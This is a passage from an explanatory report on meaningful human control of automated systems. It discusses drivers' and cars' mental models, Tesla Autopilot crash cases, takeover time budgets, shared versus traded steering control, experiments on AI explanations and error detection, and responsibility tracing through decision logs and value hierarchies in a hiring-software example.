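Property 2 concerns the representations that people and machines act on. These matter because a car can keep within its moral domain only if it recognises the situations the domain describes, and its driver can correct it only if she knows what it has failed to recognise.

Researchers often call such a representation a mental model. A driver's mental model lets her explain what the car has just done, predict what it will do next and decide whether to step in. The car's representation consists of data and rules, and some of the rules are assumptions its programmers may never have stated, for example that a driver who presses the accelerator is watching the road.

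Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list what both sides need to represent, including the reasons in the moral operational design domain. For the conditionally automated car, the list could look like this:

| Subject | What the driver needs to know | What the car's software needs to represent |
|---|---|---|
| The task | She must supervise the whole trip | The route and the manoeuvres it requires |
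| Roles | Who is steering and who will brake at this moment | The same, and whether the driver is ready to take over |
| Surroundings | Traffic, signs and roadworks | The positions and movements of the same objects |
| The other's abilities and limits | Where the sensors and software tend to fail | How long a person takes to look up, understand and act |
| Moral reasons | Why the car waits behind a cyclist | A rule on overtaking, with an exception for avoiding a collision |

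The two columns differ, as they should, because the driver does not need the coordinates of every object and the software does not need her reason for going to work. But the representations have to agree where one party's action depends on the other's, as it does with braking. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, describe human-robot teams in which the robot runs on a cycle of sensing, planning and acting while the designers model the person in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They aim for sufficient sharing of information, because too much can be as big a problem as too little.

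Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require human and machine representations to be appropriate as well as compatible, because the two can agree and both be wrong. If a driver and a car both represent a closed lane as open, their representations are compatible, but the car will still hit the barrier. They leave designers to decide how detailed the representations should be, such as whether a car needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also her age and intentions.

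### A driver and a car that each left the braking to the other

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a driver who believes that the car has control while the car's software assigns control to the driver. Something close to this happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and adjusts speed under the driver's supervision. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the sequence:

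1. Autopilot steers the car and limits its speed to 45 miles per hour on this kind of road.
2. McGee presses the accelerator and reaches 62 miles per hour. This overrides the cruise control, but the car continues to steer.
3. About 66 seconds before the crash, a visual alert warns him that the cruise control will not brake.
4. McGee drops his phone and reaches down for it. The car detects a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounds no alarm and does not apply its emergency brakes.
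5. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert, according to one footnote in the order. Another footnote says that McGee received no alert after the one in step 3.
6. The car hits the Tahoe, which strikes two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The cruise control left the braking to McGee because he was pressing the accelerator. According to the plaintiffs, McGee thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He knew it would not stop at signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. His mental model was therefore largely right, but wrong about the one function he was relying on. The parties dispute whether pressing the accelerator also disabled emergency braking, so it is still unclear why the car did not brake.

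The alert in step 3 had the right content, but it came more than a minute before the danger, and McGee was looking at the floor when he needed the warning. The alert in step 5 came too late. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 28 metres a second, so 46 metres remained. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have had about 4 metres left to brake.

The best moment for a different signal was during step 4, when McGee had looked down and the car had detected the obstacles. Tesla designed its collision warning to monitor up to 160 metres (525 feet) ahead, and a loud alarm at that distance would have given him almost six seconds. If he needed 42 metres to react and about 50 to brake hard, he could have stopped in time. This assumes the car could detect the Tahoe from that far away, which the order does not establish. The alarm would also have had to sound different from the car's routine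 inattention warnings, since McGee had already heard five of them on that drive.

A clearer display in step 2 might have corrected McGee's mental model earlier. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display always show the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which it will change. A message such as "You must brake" could have stayed on for as long as he pressed the accelerator. Designers can also add an interlock, so that the machine gives up a function only after clear signs that the person has taken it over. Pressing the accelerator is poor evidence that a driver is ready to brake, since it shows only that he wants to go faster.

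A jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible in August 2025, and in July 2026 three state attorneys general were asking an appeals court to overturn the award, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

The accelerator was also at issue in a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, where a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said he had been using Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and so "overrode" the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Both statements can be true if Autopilot was on when he pressed the pedal, but they do not establish what he expected the car to do.

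### Three meanings of "competence"

In the hiring example, the human and machine representations of competence need to agree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that the meanings of soft skills such as teamwork and creativity are fluid, context-dependent and open to dispute.

Suppose a job requires teamwork. The employer means the ability to settle disagreements between departments. An applicant takes it to mean helping struggling colleagues, and describes a time when she did so. The software that scores her answer treats teamwork as whatever was correlated with good performance reviews. If past managers favoured people who spoke confidently, she may get a low score for hesitating, even if her answer is good by both her own standard and the employer's.

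Neither side is likely to notice such a mismatch. To prevent it, the employer could write down what teamwork involves in this job, with examples, and show this to applicants before they record their answers. Recruiters could then use the written definition to score a sample of answers without seeing the software's scores. If the two sets of scores diverge, the software is measuring something else. Even if they agree, the definition itself may be poor, so applicants and staff need a way to challenge it.

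### Design methods

Co-active design, the method that Johnson and colleagues developed, starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on each other. It has three requirements:

- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to the other.
- Predictability: each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
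- Directability: each party can influence the other's behaviour, through commands but also through suggestions and warnings.

To find out what these mean for a given system, designers draw up an interdependence table. They divide the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each step needs. They then rate how well one party could perform the step and how far the other could support it, and repeat the exercise with the roles reversed. A few rows for the conditionally automated car, with the car as performer, might read:

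| Step | The car's capacity | The driver's support | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a marked lane | It can do this alone | Optional | A sign that automated steering is on |
| Recognise a temporary road closure | It can do this, but unreliably | She can catch what it misses | A display of the closures it has detected |
| Brake while the driver presses the accelerator | It cannot do this if the pedal overrides braking | Essential | A lasting message that she must brake, and an alarm if there is an obstacle ahead |

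Ecological interface design draws on knowledge of how people process information to present complex data in a form they can grasp quickly. For example, a driver who sees her speed as a number has to work out whether she can stop, but a shaded area on the road ahead can show her directly.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays of this kind in a driving simulator with 48 people. They studied silent failures, in which a car misses a hazard and gives no warning. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded safety margin. A third saw both, and a fourth had no such display. Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. When the car missed a hazard, the display showed no box around it or showed the planned path running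 straight into it.

Showing what the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and showing its intentions increased their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by increasing awareness. The value of greater trust is doubtful here, since the car was about to hit something. The groups were small, with about 12 people per display, and all participants were already familiar with driver assistance. Such a display also would not have helped McGee while he was looking at the floor.

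A machine can also show what it is about to do through its behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that an AI component could test whether a person is aware of its planned action before carrying it out. For example, a car about to change lanes could edge towards the line and check whether the driver looks up. A driver who does nothing may agree with the manoeuvre or may be asleep, so the car should go ahead only if she gives a clear sign of awareness.

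### Inferring goals from behaviour

The car also has to form a representation of what the driver wants. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does and infers the goals or preferences that would explain it. In its probabilistic form, it follows Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal).

The last term requires a theory of how people act on their goals. According to *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), programs usually assume that people act optimally or with Boltzmann noise, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

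P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal).

A high β describes someone who almost always takes the best action, and a low β describes someone who acts nearly at random. Neither describes a person who plans badly and then carries out the bad plan carefully.

Suppose that a car puts the probability that its driver is going home at 80 per cent and the probability that she is going to a shop further on at 20 per cent. She drives past the exit for home. If the program assumes that people going home miss their exit only 2 per cent of the time, while people going to the shop always pass it, the probability that she is going home falls to

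(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.07.

But she may have been thinking only about the lorry in front, without planning further ahead. If such lapses make people miss the exit 20 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.16 / 0.36, or about 44 per cent. A car using this figure would have good reason to ask her, rather than direct her to the shop as it would using the lower figure.

The 2020 paper models people as planners with limited resources, who search a few steps ahead, act on a partial plan and then plan again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes mistakes about goals, plans and actions. A driver might set off for a meeting on the wrong day, choose a road that is closed, or switch on the wipers when she meant to indicate. Such models make goal inference more tolerant of mistakes, but the same behaviour can still come from a good plan for one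 goal or a bad plan for another. A program that only observes behaviour needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that, for this reason, inverse reinforcement learning is probably insufficient, and they recommend testing a machine's assumptions about people against evidence.

### Whether explanations help people detect errors

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed support to the idea that explaining an AI component's output helps people understand the component, because explanations often make people more confident without making them better at noticing errors.

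Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the image areas that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

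*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar result for people labelling news. With AI predictions and explanations, their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups and selected questions so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer rejected it and found the right one in 27.5 per cent of those cases. People who also saw an explanation written by a language model did so in 47.5 per cent. Overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent with these explanations and 48.5 per cent without, and the AI alone scored 60 per cent. A plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question more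 easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. Even so, people with explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

One-sided explanations may be part of the problem. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems, with AI answers of which half were wrong. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

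| What people saw with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning text judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. The drop in the share of wrong answers people accepted, from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, is also uncertain. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, roughly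 as large as the drop.

Experience with AI also seems to affect how people respond to its explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the two differed, people with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3 per cent) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). For people with experience, the figures were 36.9 and 51.1 per cent.

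Not every experiment finds that explanations raise confidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no effect of the type of explanation on confidence or trust, although participants rated both kinds as more helpful than none. Participants could also see the evidence, and some compared the explanation with it to look for errors.

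People's sense that they understand a system is a poor test of whether their representations are compatible with the system's, so designers need to measure whether people catch errors. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines drivers' behaviour alongside their perceptions. Laboratory results may overstate how much explanations help. Cohen and colleagues and Palod and colleagues compared explanations using AI that was wrong in 40 or 50 per cent of cases, but people who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one, which may increase automation bias.

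In the hiring system, a fluent explanation of an applicant's low score could make a recruiter more certain of a mistaken rejection. She would be more likely to notice the mistake if the software showed the applicant's answer beside the written definition of teamwork and marked the passages that counted for and against the applicant.

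## Property 3: matching ability, authority and responsibility

A recruiter who notices that the hiring software has wrongly rejected an applicant can correct the mistake only if she has time to look into the case and permission to change the result. Property 3 concerns both. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that without them, the people who are responsible for a system are only scapegoats when something goes wrong.

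### The two inequalities

The property rests on a rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines control vehicles together:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility.

Ability is the skill to perceive the state of a system and its surroundings, decide what to do and do it. It also includes resources such as tools and time, so even an expert driver lacks the ability to steer a car with no steering wheel. Control authority is what the system's design and the rules around it permit and enable a person or machine to do. Responsibility means having to answer for a task and its results.

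These three things have no common unit, so the inequalities are easiest to read as statements about tasks:

tasks she is responsible for ⊆ tasks she has authority over ⊆ tasks she is able to perform.

Nobody should therefore be responsible for a task she cannot perform. The rule does allow people to have more ability than authority. A passenger may be a better driver than the person driving, but that does not give her the right to take the wheel. One sentence in both the preprint and the published version of the paper reverses the first inequality. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the explanation of the rule a few paragraphs earlier.

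The first inequality applies to machines too, so a car should not have authority to steer through roadworks that it cannot recognise. The second applies only to people, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard responsibility as a quality that only humans have. They give little argument for this, but it fits the theory behind the tracing condition, in which a responsible person accepts that others may fairly blame her for what she does. There is also a practical reason to limit responsibility to people, since a job applicant would have nobody to hold to account if an employer could make its software responsible for a rejection. Designers who give a task to a machine must therefore still name the engineers, managers or users who will answer for it.

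### What happens when the inequalities fail

Authority exceeds ability when a person may intervene but cannot do so effectively. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* recounts the fatal crash of Jeremy Banner in Florida on 1 March 2019. Ten seconds after he switched on his Tesla's Autopilot, a lorry with a semi-trailer turned onto the road ahead of him, and his car went under the trailer at full speed. Banner had complete authority to brake, but his ability to brake in time depended on how long the lorry was in view and whether he was watching the road.

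Responsibility exceeds authority when an organisation holds someone to account for a result that others control. Suppose the employer in the hiring example tells a recruiter that she will answer for any discrimination in the first round. The developers chose what the software scores, the head of recruitment set the pass mark, and neither will let her stop the scoring. She may be able to see from the pass rates that something is wrong, but she can only report it. If an applicant later proves discrimination, the employer will blame someone who could not have prevented it.

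The public may also blame people for more than they were able to prevent. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, a paper written as a debate, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) cite a study that asked people about a crash caused by a sudden automation failure. The driver could have prevented the crash only if he had been fully aware of the situation. Respondents blamed him rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

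The rule does not excuse people who knowingly give up an ability they had. A driver who watches a film loses the ability to take over, but she is still responsible because she could have chosen not to start the film. Her responsibility traces back to that choice, as a drunk driver's does to his drinking. Designers and employers should use the rule to decide in advance what they may ask of people.

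### A time budget for taking over

In an emergency, a driver's ability depends largely on how many seconds she has:

margin = time until harm − time to notice, understand and decide − time to act.

Researchers measure most of the middle term as takeover time, which runs from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers' reports on takeovers in real cars gave averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a design based on the average will give many people too little time.

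Suppose the conditionally automated car is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, or about 28 metres a second, towards a stationary lorry. If it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 48 metres to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds. The table compares a driver who takes over in the average time with one who takes 6.7 seconds, the longest time in one study in the review.

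| Warning before impact | Driver who takes 2.7 seconds | Driver who takes 6.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.6 seconds to spare | 1.6 seconds to spare |
| 7 seconds | 2.6 seconds to spare | 1.4 seconds too late |
| 3 seconds | 1.4 seconds too late | 5.4 seconds too late |

With a three-second warning, the average driver starts braking 0.3 seconds before impact and hits the lorry at about 91 kilometres per hour. The slower driver hits it at 100. Both have the right to intervene throughout, but the average driver can slow the car only slightly and the slower driver can't slow it at all. If a car fails without warning, the driver can start to respond only when she notices the danger herself.

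The calculation is simplified, because takeover times depend on the situation. Drivers react faster when they have less time, but Liang and colleagues found that they also tend to overreact. A driver can turn the wheel quickly without having understood what is happening.

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take back control, and Mercedes-Benz gives them ten on the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested the seven-second budget with 57 people in a driving simulator. Each participant took control nine times at 100 kilometres per hour, after doing a memory task, and had to steer around a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic participants braked harder and felt less safe, and they generally wanted more time. They performed best when five or six seconds remained after they had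 regained control, so a driver with the average takeover time needs about eight or nine seconds' warning. Real drivers may need longer, because each request in the simulator came within a minute of the start of automated driving, which left participants little time to lose track of the road.

Time can also run out in hiring, although more slowly. If the software rejects 300 applicants and each interview lasts ten minutes, a recruiter needs 50 hours to watch them all. If her employer gives her one eight-hour day, she has authority over 300 decisions but can check only 48. If she receives the scores only after the selection has finished, she cannot change any of them.

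### Loss of skill

Ability can also decline over the years while formal authority stays the same. A driver whose car does most of the driving gets little practice, yet she has to take over in the situations the car handles worst. Researchers call this loss of skill "deskilling".

De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which 300 people trained for one or eight hours to keep a model aeroplane level and on target. Those who returned after one or two years did worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. This loss matters little for a pilot who can warm up in a simulator, but a driver with a seven-second warning has no time to do so. Other research suggests that people forget procedures made up of separate steps more easily than continuous skills such as steering.

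Evidence from working life is less clear. A 2016 flight-simulator study found that short-haul pilots had better manual control than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different aircraft. In 2022, de Winter and colleagues still considered the evidence for deskilling correlational. A proper test would require one group to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it, which is hard to arrange. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration nevertheless asked airlines to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow.

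The hiring system could have a similar effect, since it replaces first-round interviews that people used to conduct. After a few years, the employer may have no staff with recent experience of judging them, and so nobody who can tell whether the scores are any good. Recruiters could keep this skill by regularly assessing some applicants without the software.

### Restoring the balance

Designers can correct an imbalance by raising a person's ability or by reducing the authority or responsibility that exceeds it. Training can raise a driver's ability by teaching her which situations the car handles badly, so that she is already watching when one arises, although it cannot give her more time to react.

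Earlier warnings give drivers more time, but no fixed warning time suits everyone. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This matched participants' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, although none of them drove with it. Oddly, the formula gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds a warning of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Warnings can also come too early, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms and ignore them.

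A fallback state protects a driver who does not respond in time. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the car brought itself to a safe stop if the driver did not take over. The driver then needs less ability, because a late response need not end in a crash. But the car must be able to stop safely even when a sensor failure caused the problem.

Some tasks should go to the machine because no person could perform them in time. For example, automatic emergency braking may act when a collision is only 0.8 seconds away. Inagaki and Sheridan question the common principle that humans must have final authority over automation. They argue that whether it holds depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities. If a carmaker gives the machine this authority, its engineers must take responsibility for when the car brakes.

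Designers can also move authority to the person who already has the ability. For example, the employer could authorize the recruiter who can read the pass rates to stop the scoring. If the employer refuses, it should make the head of recruitment responsible for discrimination instead.

### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide their work. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) set out five such patterns and ask what each requires of the people in control.

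| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One person directs the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the current situation, including what is morally at stake | A small surveillance drone with one operator |
| Distributed real-time control | Several people direct it together | A complete picture between them, and good communication | A Reaper drone with a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst |
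| Prior control | A person gives exact instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee the situations the machine will meet | A drone that photographs a village along a route avoiding sacred buildings |
| Goal-based control | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the machine will pursue the goal | A navigation system that plans a route |
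| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when necessary | Justified trust, which grows gradually | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

The patterns show that people can sometimes control events that happen too fast for them to react to. Nobody can approve each step of a defence against hypersonic missiles, but a person can decide beforehand what the system may do. Her ability to control it then depends on how well she can predict the situation rather than how quickly she reacts. If the drone over the village encounters a funeral procession that its operator did not foresee, she may lose meaningful control even though the drone follows her instructions exactly.

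Researchers disagree about how far ahead people can foresee events. Van Diggelen and colleagues count the Harpy, a weapon that searches for enemy radars without further human involvement, as an example of prior control. They reason that its operator has to predict only the next two hours, and that its makers did not design it for unpredictable places such as cities. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider control at the planning stage insufficient. The two-hour argument is much weaker for the newer Harpy NG, whose operator has to predict up to nine hours ahead.

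Van Diggelen and colleagues want designers to choose a more complex pattern only for a compelling reason, since these patterns make systems harder to test and responsibility harder to assign. In the hiring example, the head of recruitment exercises prior control when she sets the pass mark, but she cannot foresee every kind of applicant. A recruiter who reviews doubtful cases in real time can handle some of those she did not foresee.

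### Shared and traded control

When a person and a machine can both steer, they can take turns or steer together. In traded control, they perform the same task at different times. In shared control, they perform it at the same time. The debate in de Winter and colleagues concerns haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's steering as a force on the wheel and can follow it or push against it. In simplified form:

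- traded control: steering torque = the driver's torque or the automation's torque;
- shared control: steering torque = the driver's torque + the automation's torque.

The simulator study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* used both. In its version of traded control, the automation's authority fell to zero when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel. The authority began to return once her torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

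Suppose the automation has failed to detect a motorcyclist and steers left towards him with a torque of 1 newton metre, while the driver steers right with 1.5. Under traded control, the automation disengages and her full 1.5 newton metres turn the wheel to the right. Under shared control, the automation's torque is subtracted from hers, leaving only 0.5 newton metres, so she has to push harder to steer as sharply. But she also feels the wheel pull left as soon as the car starts to turn towards the motorcyclist, and the study's drivers reacted faster under shared control.

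Traded control gives the driver more authority when she intervenes, but all at once. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* that drivers need some time to stabilise the car after such a switch. Abbink, who defends shared control in the debate, argues that continuous contact keeps drivers aware of the situation and of the automation's limits. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while those with traded control took over too late.

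Shared control also has drawbacks. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113 kilometres per hour with it and 106 without it, and the higher speed left them less time to react. The engineers prevented this by reducing the guidance above a set speed. Drivers may also keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander, and they may lose skill because the wheel guides their movements. De Winter, who defends traded control, points out that nobody has shown which method causes more deskilling.

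### Whether human control sacrifices the benefits of automation

De Winter's main objection is that a system that depends on human input also keeps human error. In a simulator experiment on emergency steering, the automation always steered around a pedestrian when it worked as intended, but drivers with shared control sometimes prevented this. He estimates that if the automation acted correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 emergencies and steered into danger in the rest, there would be 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Shared control also brings only small gains in ordinary driving. In one study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with it and 8.7 without it.

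These figures are a good reason to let machines handle emergencies that people cannot, which Property 3 already recommends. People only need to be able to intervene in tasks for which they remain responsible. A passenger in a driverless taxi is not responsible for any of its driving. The company has the relevant ability and authority, since it can change the software or take its cars off the freeway. A carmaker can get the full benefit of automation if it accepts responsibility for what the car does. Property 3 rules out a car that does nearly all the driving but leaves its driver responsible for failures she has no time to correct.

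The hard cases are systems that may be safer than people on average but for which no company will accept responsibility. Keeping a driver able to intervene may mean lower speeds, fewer permitted roads or a less capable machine, and some people the automation would have saved may die. Abbink would use shared control for as long as the law holds drivers responsible. Petermeijer, the third author, takes a middle position, recommending traded control in simple, structured settings where the car can warn the driver early and bring itself to safety, and shared control where its limits are poorly defined and the surroundings change quickly. In the most complex settings, such as city centres with mixed traffic, he expects drivers will have to switch off even shared control. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the boundaries will move as automation improves.

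## Property 4: linking machine actions to responsible people

Property 4 requires two links between a system's actions and the people responsible for them, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the forward link and the backward link. There is a forward link if a person who makes a morally weighty decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software later carries the decision out. There is a backward link if an investigator can readily identify the human decisions behind any consequence of the system. For example, a company that accepts responsibility for its cars still has to find out, after a crash, which of its decisions contributed to it.

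### How one link can exist without the other

Suppose the head of recruitment in the hiring example raises the pass mark from 60 to 70. She thinks carefully about whom this will exclude and accepts that she is responsible for it, but she makes the change in a settings menu that keeps no history. When a rejected applicant complains eight months later, the pass mark has changed twice more and the developers have retrained the software, so nobody can work out which decision led to the rejection. The backward link is missing, although the forward link existed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that tracing fails in such a case even if everyone involved acted responsibly.

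Another employer might keep records complete enough to show within minutes which developer added tone of voice as an input and which manager approved it. However, the developer saw the change as a technical improvement, and the manager assumed that the developer had checked it for bias, so neither knew that they were making a moral decision.

Forward links are also missing in the car industry. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners objected to the way driver assistance was coming onto the market, because nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand it. It would be easy to find out who built a given car, who sold it and who licensed its driver, but these people may never have considered whether teaching the driver was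 their job.

### Whether the stricter form of tracing is justified

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that Property 4 may demand more than the original tracing condition, because it adds actual awareness and an inspectable record. It also applies to everyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system, whereas the tracing condition requires only one suitable person.

The case for an inspectable record is strong. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, describe four kinds of responsibility gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished in 2021:

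- Culpability gap: nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- Moral accountability gap: people become less able to understand their own behaviour and explain it to each other.
- Public accountability gap: citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
- Active responsibility gap: the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

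The original tracing condition mainly addresses culpability. If a public agency refuses someone a benefit, she needs a record that leads from the refusal to the decisions behind it. It does not help her that an engineer could in principle understand the software. Closing the active responsibility gap requires awareness before any harm occurs, which the forward link is meant to provide.

Requiring actual awareness is harder to defend, but it is justified if we treat the forward link as a requirement on the system's design rather than a condition for blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues relate the link to the knowledge condition, the philosophical principle that people must be aware of their responsibility when they decide. If awareness were a condition for blame, a company could protect its staff by telling them nothing. An engineer who never wondered how voice scoring would affect people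 who stammer may be to blame precisely because she should have wondered. If the link is instead a design requirement, its absence means that the system is not fully under meaningful human control, and the engineer may still be to blame.

The backward link is too demanding if "any consequence" includes every small steering correction a car makes. A designer would do better to list the consequences worth tracing, such as every injury or every rejected application.

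### Decision logs

The most direct tool is a log of human decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to log and report all relevant decisions about a system's design and use, and about the policies that govern it. For an applicant who scored 64, the backward link might look like this:

| What happened | The human decision behind it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Her score was below the pass mark of 70 | Raising the pass mark from 60 | Head of recruitment, in March |
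| Her hesitant voice lowered her score | Using tone of voice as an input | Lead developer, the previous May |
| The software associated hesitation with poor work | Training it on past managers' reviews | Lead developer and personnel director, the previous January |
| No recruiter watched her interview | Reviewing only applicants within five points of the pass mark | Head of recruitment, in March |

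The employer can fill in the first and last rows from its own records. The middle rows also require an analysis of the software, because it learned from the data to count hesitation against people. No person decided that it should, and the closest human decisions were the choices of data and inputs.

A good log can show who made a decision, when they made it and what information was on the screen. It can also help to establish why an applicant was rejected. If the applicant's score would have passed under the employer's old pass mark, then raising the mark caused the rejection. Finding out what would have happened with different training data is much harder, because the developers would have to build another version of the software.

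Nobody can tell from a log whether the head of recruitment understood the information on her screen, or how much blame she deserves. A log may also leave out omissions. If nobody thought of testing the software on people who stammer, there was no decision to record. A list of decisions would not have included the unchecked doors on the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* either. To catch omissions, an organisation has to list the necessary checks in advance, so that a missing entry stands out. Someone whose conduct is not in question should also be able to inspect the log, because staff who expect an investigation may write entries mainly to protect themselves.

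### Value hierarchies

Logs record decisions, but they do not necessarily show what was morally at stake in them. For this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend value hierarchies, which break a broad value down into norms for a particular setting and then into concrete design requirements. Here is one for the value of fairness in the hiring system, with an extra column for the person who answers for each requirement:

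| Norm that follows from fairness | Design requirement | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends only on abilities the job needs | The developers remove tone of voice unless tests show that it predicts performance in the job | Lead developer |
| The same answer gets the same score in any accent | Before each release, speakers with different accents record the same 40 answers, and their scores may differ by at most two points | Head of testing |
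| A person can correct a wrongful rejection | Every rejection notice explains how to request a review, and the recruiter has 20 minutes and permission to reverse the result | Head of recruitment |
| Nobody changes the standard without considering whom it affects | Before accepting a new pass mark, the software displays how many applicants it would have excluded in the last round and requires a written reason | Head of recruitment |

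We can read the document from left to right to learn how the employer intends to achieve fairness, and from right to left to learn why each requirement exists. If a finance manager wants to cut reviews from 20 minutes to five, she can see which norm she would be weakening and whom she must persuade, which supports the forward link. An investigator can later use the same document to trace a five-minute review to the person who approved it. This supports the backward link.

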